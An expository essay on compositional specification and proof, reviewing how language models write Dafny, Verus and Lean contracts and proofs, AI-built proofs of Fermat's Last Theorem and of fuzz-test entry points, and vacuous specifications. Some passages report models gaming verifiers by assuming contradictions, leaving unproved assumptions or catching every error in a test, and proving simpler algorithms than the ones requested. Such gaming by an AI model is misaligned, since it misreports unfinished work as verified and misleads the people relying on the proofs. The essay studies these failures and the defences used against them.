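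Leaks of secret information are harder to rule out, because a Hoare triple describes one run at a time. To prove that a program doesn't leak a key, one has to show that an outsider can't distinguish between runs that differ only in the key. For example, a contract might let a function return either of two error codes. An implementation that chooses the code according to one bit of the key satisfies the contract but reveals that bit.

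Running time can leak a key too. One remedy is to mark each value in the source code as secret or public, and to forbid branches, comparisons and divisions on secret values. A tool can check this one function at a time. Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a talk at the OpenSSL Conference, reports that verification work on libcrux exposed KyberSlash, a division in several encryption libraries whose duration depended on secret data. But the check covers only the source code, and an optimising compiler may reintroduce the forbidden branches. To address this, Gilles Barthe and colleagues modified the CompCert compiler in 2020 and proved that its translation keeps such code free of secret-dependent timing, under their model of what an attacker can observe. The xv6 proof does not cover leakage, so it does not rule out that one process can learn another's data.

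Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, objects more broadly in the 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which caused the software to shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up.

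Proponents of compositional proof can reply that a requirement on the whole can be divided among the parts once somebody has written it down. "No user program can corrupt the kernel's memory" is a requirement on an entire computer, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich derived it from separate proofs about functions, instructions and devices. For the lander, the requirement would be that the engines keep running until the craft is on the ground. The proof would need a guarantee that the legs signal touchdown only when the craft has landed. An engineer trying to establish that guarantee would have had reason to check what the sensors do while the legs unfold.

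That would have helped only if the engineer then found the right answer, which depends on facts about landing legs that proof rules do not supply. Leveson's objection is therefore weaker for an operating-system kernel, where a formal model can describe most of what the hardware may do, than for a hospital or a chemical plant, where much depends on what people do under pressure.

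## Can AI systems specify and prove programs part by part?

In the square-root example, the proof of `layout` worked with one contract for `isqrt` and failed with a weaker one, although the code was the same. So whoever writes a contract has to anticipate which facts about the function the proofs of its callers will rely on. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this.

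### Restoring deleted contracts

Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, uses Dafny, a programming language with contracts and a built-in verifier. The 2025 version has 300 programs that the verifier accepts. Each program is a chain of two to five functions from solutions to programming exercises, and each function's output is the next one's input. Xu and colleagues deleted all the contracts but left the code, the loop invariants and the assertions (statements inside a function that the verifier must also prove). A model then had to write new contracts that would let the verifier accept the whole program.

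They tested 13 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro from Google, three models from DeepSeek and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7% of the programs given eight attempts at each. Three models solved none. Xu and colleagues report an average of 3.69%, but the scores they list for the 13 models average about 1.3%. Even the weakest model wrote valid syntax for 86% of the programs within eight attempts, so Dafny's grammar was not the obstacle.

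Xu and colleagues' 2026 version, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, has 400 programs, made up of 300 chains kept from the earlier version and 100 new programs whose functions call each other in other patterns. The best model solved 2% of the chains in eight attempts, and most models solved less than 1%. Both versions cite success rates above 58% on older benchmarks that test one function at a time.

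For the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures by cause. In 39% of them, a contract did not fit the rest of the chain, often because it left something out. In one case, the contract for a function that sums a number's digits omitted that the result is at least 0. The code never returns a negative number, but the next function requires a non-negative input, and the verifier could not prove that it would get one. The weak contract for `isqrt` broke the proof of `layout` in the same way.

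In another 22% of the failures, the model's output contradicted the code or itself. One model's output included the claim that 0 ≥ 1. In 14%, the model failed to reason consistently over several steps, for example by writing a loop invariant that a pass through the loop can make false. The remaining quarter were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems.

### Answering with and without a verifier

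Xu and colleagues blame the architecture of language models, which they think lacks what compositional reasoning needs. But they also used a language model to build their benchmark. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to translate 1,200 working chains of Python functions into Dafny, including contracts. It succeeded less than 5% of the time when translating a whole program in one step. So they had it translate one fragment at a time, run the verifier on each, and revise up to ten times in response to the errors. This produced 564 verified programs, or 47% of the 1,200, and the 300 benchmark programs come from these.

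Claude Sonnet 4 had therefore written working contracts for every program in the benchmark. When Xu and colleagues tested the same model on those programs without the verifier's feedback, it solved 3.33% of them in eight attempts.

The two tasks differ slightly. When the model built the benchmark, it could adjust code, invariants and contracts until they fitted together. In the test, it had to work with fixed invariants that suited contracts it could not see. Xu and colleagues also kept only programs for which the method had worked. Even so, the gap between the results is too large to blame on the architecture they share.

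Error messages are especially useful for writing contracts. If `isqrt` has the weak postcondition r ≥ 0, the verifier reports that it cannot prove the divisor in `layout` is at least 1. This message shows which fact is missing and where the program needs it. A model that makes eight separate attempts without seeing the message may leave out the same fact every time. Xu and colleagues found that going from four attempts to eight hardly helped, and took this as a sign that the models had reached the limit of their ability. It could equally mean that the models lacked feedback on what was wrong.

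Results from 2026 support the second reading. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that generates Dafny programs and repairs them in a loop with the verifier. On LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of hard programming problems, its success rate was substantially higher than GPT-5.5's baseline rate. The software around a model matters for single functions too. *DafnyPro* (2026) reached 86% on DafnyBench, one of the older benchmarks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that came first on DafnyCOMP with 7%. The best earlier result with that model on DafnyBench was 16 percentage points lower.

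Some evidence still supports Xu and colleagues' view. With the verifier's help, Claude Sonnet 4 failed on more than half of the chains, and incomplete specifications were the largest single cause. When they tried programs whose functions call each other in arbitrary patterns, the success rate fell from 47% to below 8%. According to the 2026 version, the difficulty persists when models can use more computation on each answer. Composition was clearly hard for the models of 2025. However, the near-zero scores measure how often a model writes a full set of matching contracts without checking any of them, and a programmer with a verifier has little reason to work that way.

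Other differences between the benchmarks also confound the comparison with single functions. DafnyBench deletes the invariants and assertions and keeps the contracts, while DafnyCOMP does the reverse. DafnyCOMP's programs are also harder and need about three and a half times as many annotations. Measuring how much of the drop comes from composition would require a test that deletes the contracts of single functions as difficult as those in the chains.

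All 13 models from 2025 are now more than a year old, and newer ones take on larger programs. One benchmark asks coding agents to write both the code and the proofs for whole repositories. In August 2026, the strongest agent on that benchmark solved 27 of the 43 tasks.

### Specification, code and proof

DafnyCOMP starts from finished code. In ordinary use, an AI system would get a description in English and have to produce a specification, code that meets it, and a proof that it does. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested these three tasks separately and together on 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The model must write its solutions in the language Rust and verify them with Verus, a verifier for Rust.

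GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the ten models they tested. It wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.16%, and a valid proof for 13.82%. If success at one job had no bearing on success at the others, it would manage all three on

0.9751 × 0.5716 × 0.1382 = 0.077, or 7.7% of the problems.

When it had to do everything itself, it succeeded on 6.76%, or 68 problems.

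The two figures are close, but this doesn't show that the three jobs succeed or fail independently, because two opposite effects may roughly cancel out. A problem with a complicated algorithm is probably hard to specify and hard to prove, which would push the combined rate above 7.7%. But in the complete task the model has to prove its own code against its own specification, and a mismatch between them makes the attempt fail, which would lower the rate. Even if the model wrote correct code every time, the product would rise only to 7.9%, so better code would hardly matter.

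Xie and colleagues gave a coding agent more help when they produced the reference proofs in VeriContest. They first wrote 91 solutions by hand, then gave the agent a collection of lemmas and example proofs from those solutions. The agent ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model than GPT-5.5, and repaired its proofs until Verus accepted them. If it had not finished a problem within 20 minutes, an expert advised it or completed the proof, and the team dropped problems that took more than another 20 minutes. So an older model could prove many of these programs when it had tools, examples and occasional human help.

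Coding agents have also solved nearly all of a smaller benchmark, CLEVER, which has 161 problems in Lean and likewise covers specification, code and proof. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded on 98.1% of the entries whose premises are consistent. Leaving out the others makes sense because anything can be proved from contradictory premises.

Scores between 2% and 98% can all be accurate, because the tests give the models different things and ask for different things back:

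| Test | What the model gets | What it must write | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Code and contracts | Invariants and assertions | 92.7%, with *AxDafny* |
| DafnyCOMP, 2026 chains | Code, invariants and assertions | Contracts | 2% in eight attempts |
| VeriContest, proof only | Code and specification | Proof | 13.82% |
| VeriContest, complete task | A description in English | Specification, code and proof | 6.76% |

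The easiest of these tasks is proving a short function correct when somebody else has written its contract. The best results on DafnyBench rose from about 68% to over 92% as the models and the software around them improved. Deciding what the contract should be is a separate skill. The verifier helps by detecting contracts that are too weak for a caller, but it can't detect that every contract in the program is useless, because programs with useless contracts also pass verification.

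### Splitting a hard proof

When a proof is too hard to find in one go, a mathematician looks for lemmas, smaller statements that are easier to prove and together imply the result. Prometheus does something similar for programs: it splits a program, proves the pieces and recombines them. On the photograph grid, a split of this kind could produce three tasks:

1. Prove that `isqrt` meets its contract.
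2. Prove the lemma that if n ≥ 1, r\*r ≤ n and n < (r+1)\*(r+1), then r ≥ 1.
3. Prove that `layout` never divides by zero, using the contract of `isqrt` and the lemma without looking at how anyone proved them.

The first task needs a loop invariant but no knowledge of photographs. The second is pure arithmetic. Different agents can work on all three tasks at the same time, and a failure is easier to locate than in one long proof. If the lemma and `isqrt` verify but `layout` does not, the lemma or the contract is too weak. If attempts to prove the lemma fail, it may be false or need splitting again.

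An AI system can safely invent the lemmas, because the verifier will reject false ones and useless ones only waste time. People need to check the statement at the top (here, that `layout` never divides by zero) but not the lemmas below it.

Proving a program part by part works only if every part has a proof. Verus has commands that make it accept a statement without proof or a function without checking its body. These let a programmer prove the caller first and the called function later. But an agent that leaves one in place can make an entire program pass by assuming the hardest part. Xie and colleagues therefore ran Verus with an option that forbids these commands.

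### Fermat's Last Theorem as a divided proof

The largest example of this kind of division comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians had expected a computer-checkable version to take years to write. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote one in Lean in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

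The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had designed for joint work on large proofs.

Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem statement to the statements its proof relies on. Agents consult the graph to decide what to prove next, so none of them has to remember the whole plan. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent can use a theorem by loading only its statement, and Lean has less to compile. Each statement also has a description in ordinary English, so agents can search for a result and avoid proving it again.

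This is an unusually pure example of Parnas's principle, in which the statement is the interface and the proof is the hidden decision. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, of which less than 3% turned out to be unnecessary. The final proof used 29,500 of them, with an average of roughly 440 lines per theorem used. Peng's only mathematical guidance was occasional remarks about which topic to work on soon.

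Proofs are easier to divide than programs. A theorem has no memory that another theorem could overwrite, and the time its proof takes to check doesn't matter to the proofs that use it. An agent can replace a theorem's proof with a completely different one without breaking anything that depends on the theorem. Engineers have to work hard to give software modules even part of this independence, for example with the ownership rules in the xv6 proof. The agents also started from a good plan, a published simplification of Wiles's proof that already named the main intermediate results. For most software, someone would have to create such a plan first.

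The final check was small compared with the proof. Lean confirmed that the proof uses only its three standard axioms, so no agent had assumed a theorem instead of proving it. A separate program confirmed that the top-level statement matches the one in Mathlib. Nobody had to read the 29,500 intermediate statements to be sure of the result. Anyone who wants to build on the intermediate theorems will still need to read them, because a definition can be odd and still work for one particular proof.

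The agents used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments a model writes. This comes to about 460 tokens per line of the finished proof, counting the work they discarded. Anthropic also describes a much cheaper project, in which agents on three personal subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

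Existing software rarely comes with a plan or a specification, but much of it has fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. For each library, developers write one or more entry points, short programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. An entry point for the invoice parser would treat the bytes as an invoice file, call the parser and discard the resulting text.

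Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used these entry points as specifications. An entry point is already most of a contract. Its precondition is that the input may be any string of bytes, and its postcondition is that the program doesn't crash. The fuzzer checks this only on the inputs it tries, while a proof has to cover every possible input.

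In outline, the conversion starts with a compiler, which turns the entry point, the library and the standard C functions it calls into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The theorem is that for every input under 64 MB, this program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude writes a proof, and the verifier Rocq checks it. If the developers of a compression library had written an assertion that decompressing the data gives back the original, the theorem would cover that too.

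EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the processor, a model of how Linux responds to the program's requests, and a fixed amount of memory. Each program must run as a single thread and contain all the code it needs.

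The proofs come to about 180 million lines. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions takes around 600,000 lines, or 33 lines for each machine instruction. Nobody would read proofs that long or write them by hand, but the reader needs to trust only the theorem, the models and Rocq's checking.

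Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A proof attempt can expose such a bug even if no test has triggered it, because the prover has to show that the index of a buffer write is within bounds for every input. If some rare input makes the index too large, no proof exists.

### What a proof of one entry point covers

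Each part here is a whole program with a library inside, and the theorem describes what the program does as seen from the operating system. The same theorem statement therefore works for all 239 entry points. Nobody had to write a specification for each library, a task most models did badly at in the benchmarks.

However, the theorems are of little use to anyone who uses a library as part of a larger program. Suppose a company's program calls libexpat to read an order. The theorem does not state that libexpat returns the right text, so a proof about the company's program can rely on it only for the absence of crashes. Even that holds only if the program calls the library the way the entry point does. If the entry point always closes one document before it opens the next, the theorem does not cover a program that keeps two open. Rosenblum similarly noted that tests of a part may be adequate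 for one program's use of it but not for another's.

Other proofs in the project give callers stronger guarantees. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard, so developers whose programs depend on the standard can rely on the proof without reading the code. Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. OpenNET reports that the team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. These tests were still necessary because the proof only shows that the interpreter matches the description, and checking the description itself requires running real Python.

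The proofs share some components. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) distinguishes verification work done once from work repeated for each program. Engineers build and examine the checker and the machine model once, then use them for every program. Only the statement about the individual program is new each time, and it is much shorter than the proof. In Anthropic's project, even the statement was nearly the same for every program. The shared parts deserve the most careful review, since an error in the processor model could invalidate all 239 proofs.

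### Changing the parts underneath

Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V programs that contain musl, a small version of the standard C library. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM processors and combine them with glibc, a larger C library, when the program starts. This is a minor change for the source code, since musl and glibc offer mostly the same functions, but almost everything is different for a proof about machine code.

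In September 2026, Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, began building a framework for x86 programs that use glibc. One function they had to handle, `strcmp`, compares two pieces of text. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it takes 14 instructions. The version glibc selects for the team's processor takes 316, with 45 jumps between them, and uses instructions that handle many characters at once. The glibc program also runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the musl program before it reaches the programmer's own code.

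`strcmp` has the same contract in both libraries. If a proof about a larger program relied only on that contract, someone could prove that the glibc version meets it and leave the rest of the proof alone, as with a faster `isqrt`. In practice, the compiled programs differ in many other places too. glibc also picks a version of `strcmp` to suit the processor when the program starts, so the processor model becomes part of the interface. The team's first published proof assumes one specific processor. It covers complete runs of a program from start to exit, but Leip notes that it doesn't rule out a crash during glibc's start-up. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is limited to single-threaded programs that contain all their code, so it doesn't yet cover programs that load glibc separately.

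Google DeepMind proved a more ambitious property, for code on ARM's AArch64, a processor family used in phones. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. No single function can guarantee this, because it depends on how keys are created, used and deleted over a whole conversation.

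Cryptographers usually prove secrecy for a protocol, an abstract description of which messages the two sides exchange and how they compute their keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues link such guarantees to the unmodified machine code. The protocol serves as a contract, so researchers can prove secrecy without reasoning about processor instructions and prove properties of the instructions without reasoning about attackers.

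They also divided the work between people and AI. An agent writes the specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents then searches for proofs on its own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the specification that people approved, so a prover can't make its task easier by changing the specification. People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which is far less than the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof but still a lot to review.

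### Lean-zip and the code around a proof

AI agents largely wrote the compression library lean-zip, a project led by Kim Morrison. The library has a theorem about its compressor and decompressor together, which is that the decompressor restores the original data from the compressor's output. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, notes that this has to hold at every compression setting.

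With a theorem of this form, programmers can let an AI agent rewrite the compressor for speed, and if the theorem can still be proved, no data will be lost. But the theorem only describes the compressor and decompressor together. If both swapped the same two codes, the round trip would still succeed, even though other programs could not read the compressed files. To replace only the compressor and keep exchanging files with other software, programmers also need a contract that requires each half to follow the published format.

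The two bugs found in testing were in code that this theorem does not cover. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no proof. A ZIP file contains a table of contents that lists the size of each compressed item. Lean-zip's archive code read that size and tried to allocate that much memory without checking it against the file's actual length. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the sizes first.

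The verified decompressor could not prevent the crash because the program crashed before passing it any data. A user who hears that lean-zip is verified may well expect the program not to crash on a damaged file, but the theorem covers only what happens once the data is in memory. A fuzz-test theorem of the kind Anthropic and Theorem proved would have started from the bytes of the file, so it would have covered the archive code too.

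Dividing lean-zip differently would not have helped with the other bug, the memory error in Lean's runtime, because the verified parts use the runtime too. A proof about the complete machine code would have had to include the runtime's instructions. That proof would be much longer and would need a good deal of new work whenever the runtime, the compiler or the processor changed, the same problems Leip's team faced with glibc.

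## How do we know that a specification says what was meant?

Lean-zip's theorem was true, but the program still crashed because the theorem didn't cover the code that opens archives. A verifier doesn't warn about such an omission, because it only checks the code against the specification. Someone still has to check that the specification matches what people wanted.

Testers face the same difficulty, called the oracle problem, when they have no way to decide whether an output is right. Leth (2026), in *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, gives the example of a program that reads a food journal and lists the foods that might be causing the writer's symptoms. Nobody knows the correct list, including the person who kept the journal. A common workaround is to run the code once, approve the output, and fail any later run that differs. Leth rejected this because the approved output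 would itself be a guess, and instead invented journals around a culprit chosen in advance, so that the right answer was known for each one. This works only for the kinds of culprit Leth thought of. A proof covers every input, so whoever writes its specification has to say what is right for all of them.

### Where specifications come from

Some specifications take far more human judgement than others. The following sources run roughly from least to most:

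1. The program does not crash. Nobody has to know what the program is for, which is why nearly the same theorem could serve for all 239 fuzz-test entry points. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls rules that every program should follow universal properties, and contrasts them with rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". An invoice parser that returns a blank page for every invoice never crashes.
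2. A round-trip law holds, such as decompress(compress(x)) = x. Somebody has to notice that two functions should undo each other, and for which inputs. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged obeys this law.
3. The program agrees with an existing one. People have to choose a program to trust and decide which differences matter. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, recommends writing a slow version of an algorithm next to the fast one and comparing their answers. A mistake in both versions goes unnoticed.
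4. The program follows a published standard. Experts have to turn prose into formal statements and settle whatever the prose leaves open. A standard for compressed files may fix how to decompress them and leave programmers free to compress well or badly.
5. The program does what somebody had in mind. Only that person can confirm it, and they may not know what they want until they see a wrong result. Most of a company's own payment rules start out this way, and so does nearly everything people want from a trained component.

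The third source can need hardly any judgement when the task is to change a program's form but keep its behaviour. Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the fuzz-test proofs, used it in lf-lean, a project in which AI translated a textbook's definitions and theorems from Rocq into Lean. A generator took each Rocq original and produced the statement to prove, which was that the Lean version corresponds exactly to it, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each translation. People have to check the generator only once, however many definitions it processes. The same method could apply to moving a library between programming languages if both languages have a formal description. But the translation keeps every mistake in the original, and the method doesn't work for new features because they have no original to translate.

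### A sorting routine that returns nothing

A specification can look sensible and still demand almost nothing. Here is one for a function that sorts a list of numbers:

```
sort(a) returns b:
    postcondition:  b[i] ≤ b[i+1] for every neighbouring pair in b
```

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this contract. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs that could be out of order, so the verifier accepts the proof. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would also pass. The specification is vacuous, meaning that a program can satisfy it without doing what anyone wanted.

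The usual fix is to also require that the output b is a permutation of the input a, meaning every value occurs as often in b as in a. The empty list is then correct only when the input is empty. For whole numbers, the two clauses together allow exactly one output for each input.

The contract leaves more unspecified when the function sorts invoices by amount. If ten invoices are for €120, it allows all 3,628,800 ways of ordering those ten. A clerk who had already sorted them by date might expect them to stay in date order, but the contract doesn't require that. It also sets no limit on running time. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours, can need about 500 billion comparisons for a million items, while merge sort needs about 20 million, and both satisfy the contract. The contract also doesn't specify whether the function may overwrite the original list.

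We can test whether a clause matters by deleting it and looking for a bad program that satisfies the rest of the specification. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ALGOVERI*, using Lean proofs, for some of the harder specifications in their benchmark. Their example is the clause that requires a sorting program's output to be a permutation of its input. Without it, the program could return any sorted list. This method shows that the existing clauses are needed, but it can't reveal a missing clause.

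Preconditions can be vacuous too. If no input satisfies a function's precondition, the function passes verification no matter what its code does. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar problem in a test where an AI system had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

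### Verified, but against what?

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval can conceal. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and a separate file defines what a correct maximum is. They distinguish three "failure surfaces", or places where verification can go wrong:

- Verifier acceptance fails if the verifier rejects the proof.
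- Specification binding fails if the proof goes through but the function's postcondition never refers to the definition in the separate file, perhaps because the function has no postcondition.
- Specification fidelity fails if the postcondition uses the definition but the definition is wrong. If it accepts any number that is at least 0, a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

The first experiment reproduced a 2025 method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 was run ten times on each of the 164 short exercises in the benchmark HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that did not refer to a separate definition, and 1.9% had one that did. On two other sets of exercises, that last share was 2.7% and 2.3%.

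These programs were mostly correct. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. But Dafny had proved little more than that the functions were well formed and would finish. Vempaty and colleagues criticise the practice of summarising the 2025 method by its verification rate, not the method itself, whose sample prompt has no postcondition for the model to imitate. Their own check is also crude, because it only looks for names. It rejects a useful postcondition written directly into the function, such as "the result is twice the input", and accepts a named definition that is always true. The 1.9% figure is therefore not the share of programs with a meaningful contract.

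The second experiment used their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separate definitions. Among the fully verified programs, 11.5% of the 1,080 for one set of Rust exercises failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of the 1,545 for part of the VeriContest benchmark. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. All the experiments used a single model.

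The 1,316 VeriContest programs that did pass the hidden tests are more worrying for anyone who builds systems from parts. VeriContest can also turn a postcondition into a small program and test whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 of the 1,316 (41%) passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which includes this one. Most of the others therefore had working code but a specification the benchmark rejected. A user who only runs the program may never notice, but an engineer who replaces the code with other code that meets the same contract could introduce a bug that passes verification.

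### Following the contract and ignoring the request

Better specifications solve only part of this problem. For AlgoVeri, Zhao and colleagues had experts write matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The models being tested had to write the code and the proof, and could revise both in response to the errors the verifier reported. A language model then judged whether each verified program implemented the algorithm requested in the prompt.

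Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 77 Dafny programs. The verifier accepted 43, but only 31 of those also followed the request. In Lean, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex wrote 18 programs that passed the verifier, and half of them followed the request. The gap was smaller in Verus, where 19 of Gemini's 20 verified programs followed the request.

Zhao and colleagues found two kinds of failure. Sometimes the model cheated, for example by making the verifier assume a contradiction. Engineers can prevent this by forbidding the commands involved. In other cases, the model proved the correctness of a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, if asked to write union-find, a structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, a model might leave out path compression, the shortcut that keeps lookups fast.

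The simpler algorithm fully meets its contract. Code that calls it will get correct answers, only more slowly, which doesn't matter to a user who never cared about speed. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how strictly people meant the request, and in AlgoVeri another language model made that judgment. A contract could include a limit on the number of steps, but this would make the proof harder.

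### Guessing the properties of existing code

Most existing code has no formal specification, but its names and documentation contain many clues about what it is meant to do. In property-based testing, a programmer writes down a general property and the kind of input it applies to, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that violates the property. For a sort function, the tool might try thousands of lists, while an ordinary unit test would try two or three that the programmer chose.

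In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent come up with the properties to test. The agent read the code, comments and documentation of over 100 popular Python packages, wrote and ran property-based tests, and considered whether each failure was a real bug or a bad test. It found, for instance, that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers when sampling from the Wald distribution. The agent knew from general knowledge of statistics that samples from this distribution are always positive. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

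With Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% valid, meaning the bug was real, and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. They then wrote a 15-point scoring guide based on this review and had Opus 4.1 score every report. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were both valid and worth sending.

Before sending reports in a later round, the team paid three experts to examine the most serious bugs, which took an average of an hour per bug. The team dropped any report that even one expert was unsure about and checked the rest themselves. The agent had made properties easy to produce, but people still had to spend time deciding whether they were the right ones.

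The first five reports went to the packages' maintainers with proposed fixes. Maintainers merged three of the fixes and rejected one report. The rejected report concerned a function for calculating the date of Easter, which sometimes returned a day other than Sunday when set to the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from the difference between calendar systems, so the plausible property "Easter falls on a Sunday" did not match what they meant the function to do. Maaz and colleagues write that when code makes an implicit assumption, only the maintainers can decide which property is correct.

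Guessed properties can also be vacuous. One of the agent's tests passed only because the agent had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug. People make similar mistakes. The researchers' own example of a property-based test for sorting checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

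### How much does knowing the rule help?

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. The researchers took 21 such bugs that developers had already fixed, in the database SQLite, two compression libraries and an image library. They compared four ways for a model to find them again:

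- In code review, an agent reads the source code and looks for flaws.
- In an informal proof, the model tries to argue in words that the code is correct, and looks for a bug where the argument breaks down.
- Symbolic execution follows a program's paths with symbols in place of actual values, to work out which inputs would break a rule.
- Fuzzing here used checks that the model wrote.

*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran each bug-finding method three times on every bug. When they told Claude Mythos 5 which rule the code broke, informal proofs found all 21 bugs, code review 20, symbolic execution 13 and fuzzing one. Without that hint, code review did best with 11, and informal proofs found eight.

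Informal proofs found 13 of the 21 bugs only with the hint, and code review found nine more bugs with it than without it. This suggests that coming up with the rule was often the hard part, though some of the improvement may have come because naming a rule also narrows down where to look. The fuzzing result shows that a correct rule is not enough, since a fuzzer still has to generate an input that breaks it.

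Newer models are better at finding the rules. With no hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov notes that the set is small and that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. Memorization can't explain all of the results, because the runs also found 316 other bugs, 127 of which were neither known nor fixed.

Some of the most productive targets already had an explicit rule. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, and the eBPF verifier should reject unsafe ones. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 cases where the verifier's logic was wrong. In one, it applied a rule about non-null pointers to a comparison of only 32 bits, which let an ordinary user gain extra privileges. The Rust compiler should guarantee that code in the language's safe subset never touches invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the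 Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line safe program that reads memory after freeing it. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked people who know the language to confirm the example before reporting it.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue that because proofs have become easy to produce, the main difficulty is now writing specifications and modelling the code correctly. They cite a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of the database etcd consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the original paper on the protocol that the code implements. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. In that benchmark, language models from the leading companies scored close to 100% on syntax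 but about 46% on matching the real system. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

The evidence is mixed. When GPT-5.5 attempted VeriContest on its own, it failed at proofs far more often than at specifications. With a verifier and room to revise, agents now prove far more, which supports the claim that the limit has moved from proofs to specifications. But *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the benchmark CLEVER. The benchmark's own stricter scoring accepted 81.3% on the problems that contain no errors. CLEVER's problems are short functions described in English, so a high score shows that a model can formalize an intention that is already written down.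 It is little evidence of how a model would do on etcd, where the intention has to be inferred from a large body of code, or on a payment rule that nobody wrote down.

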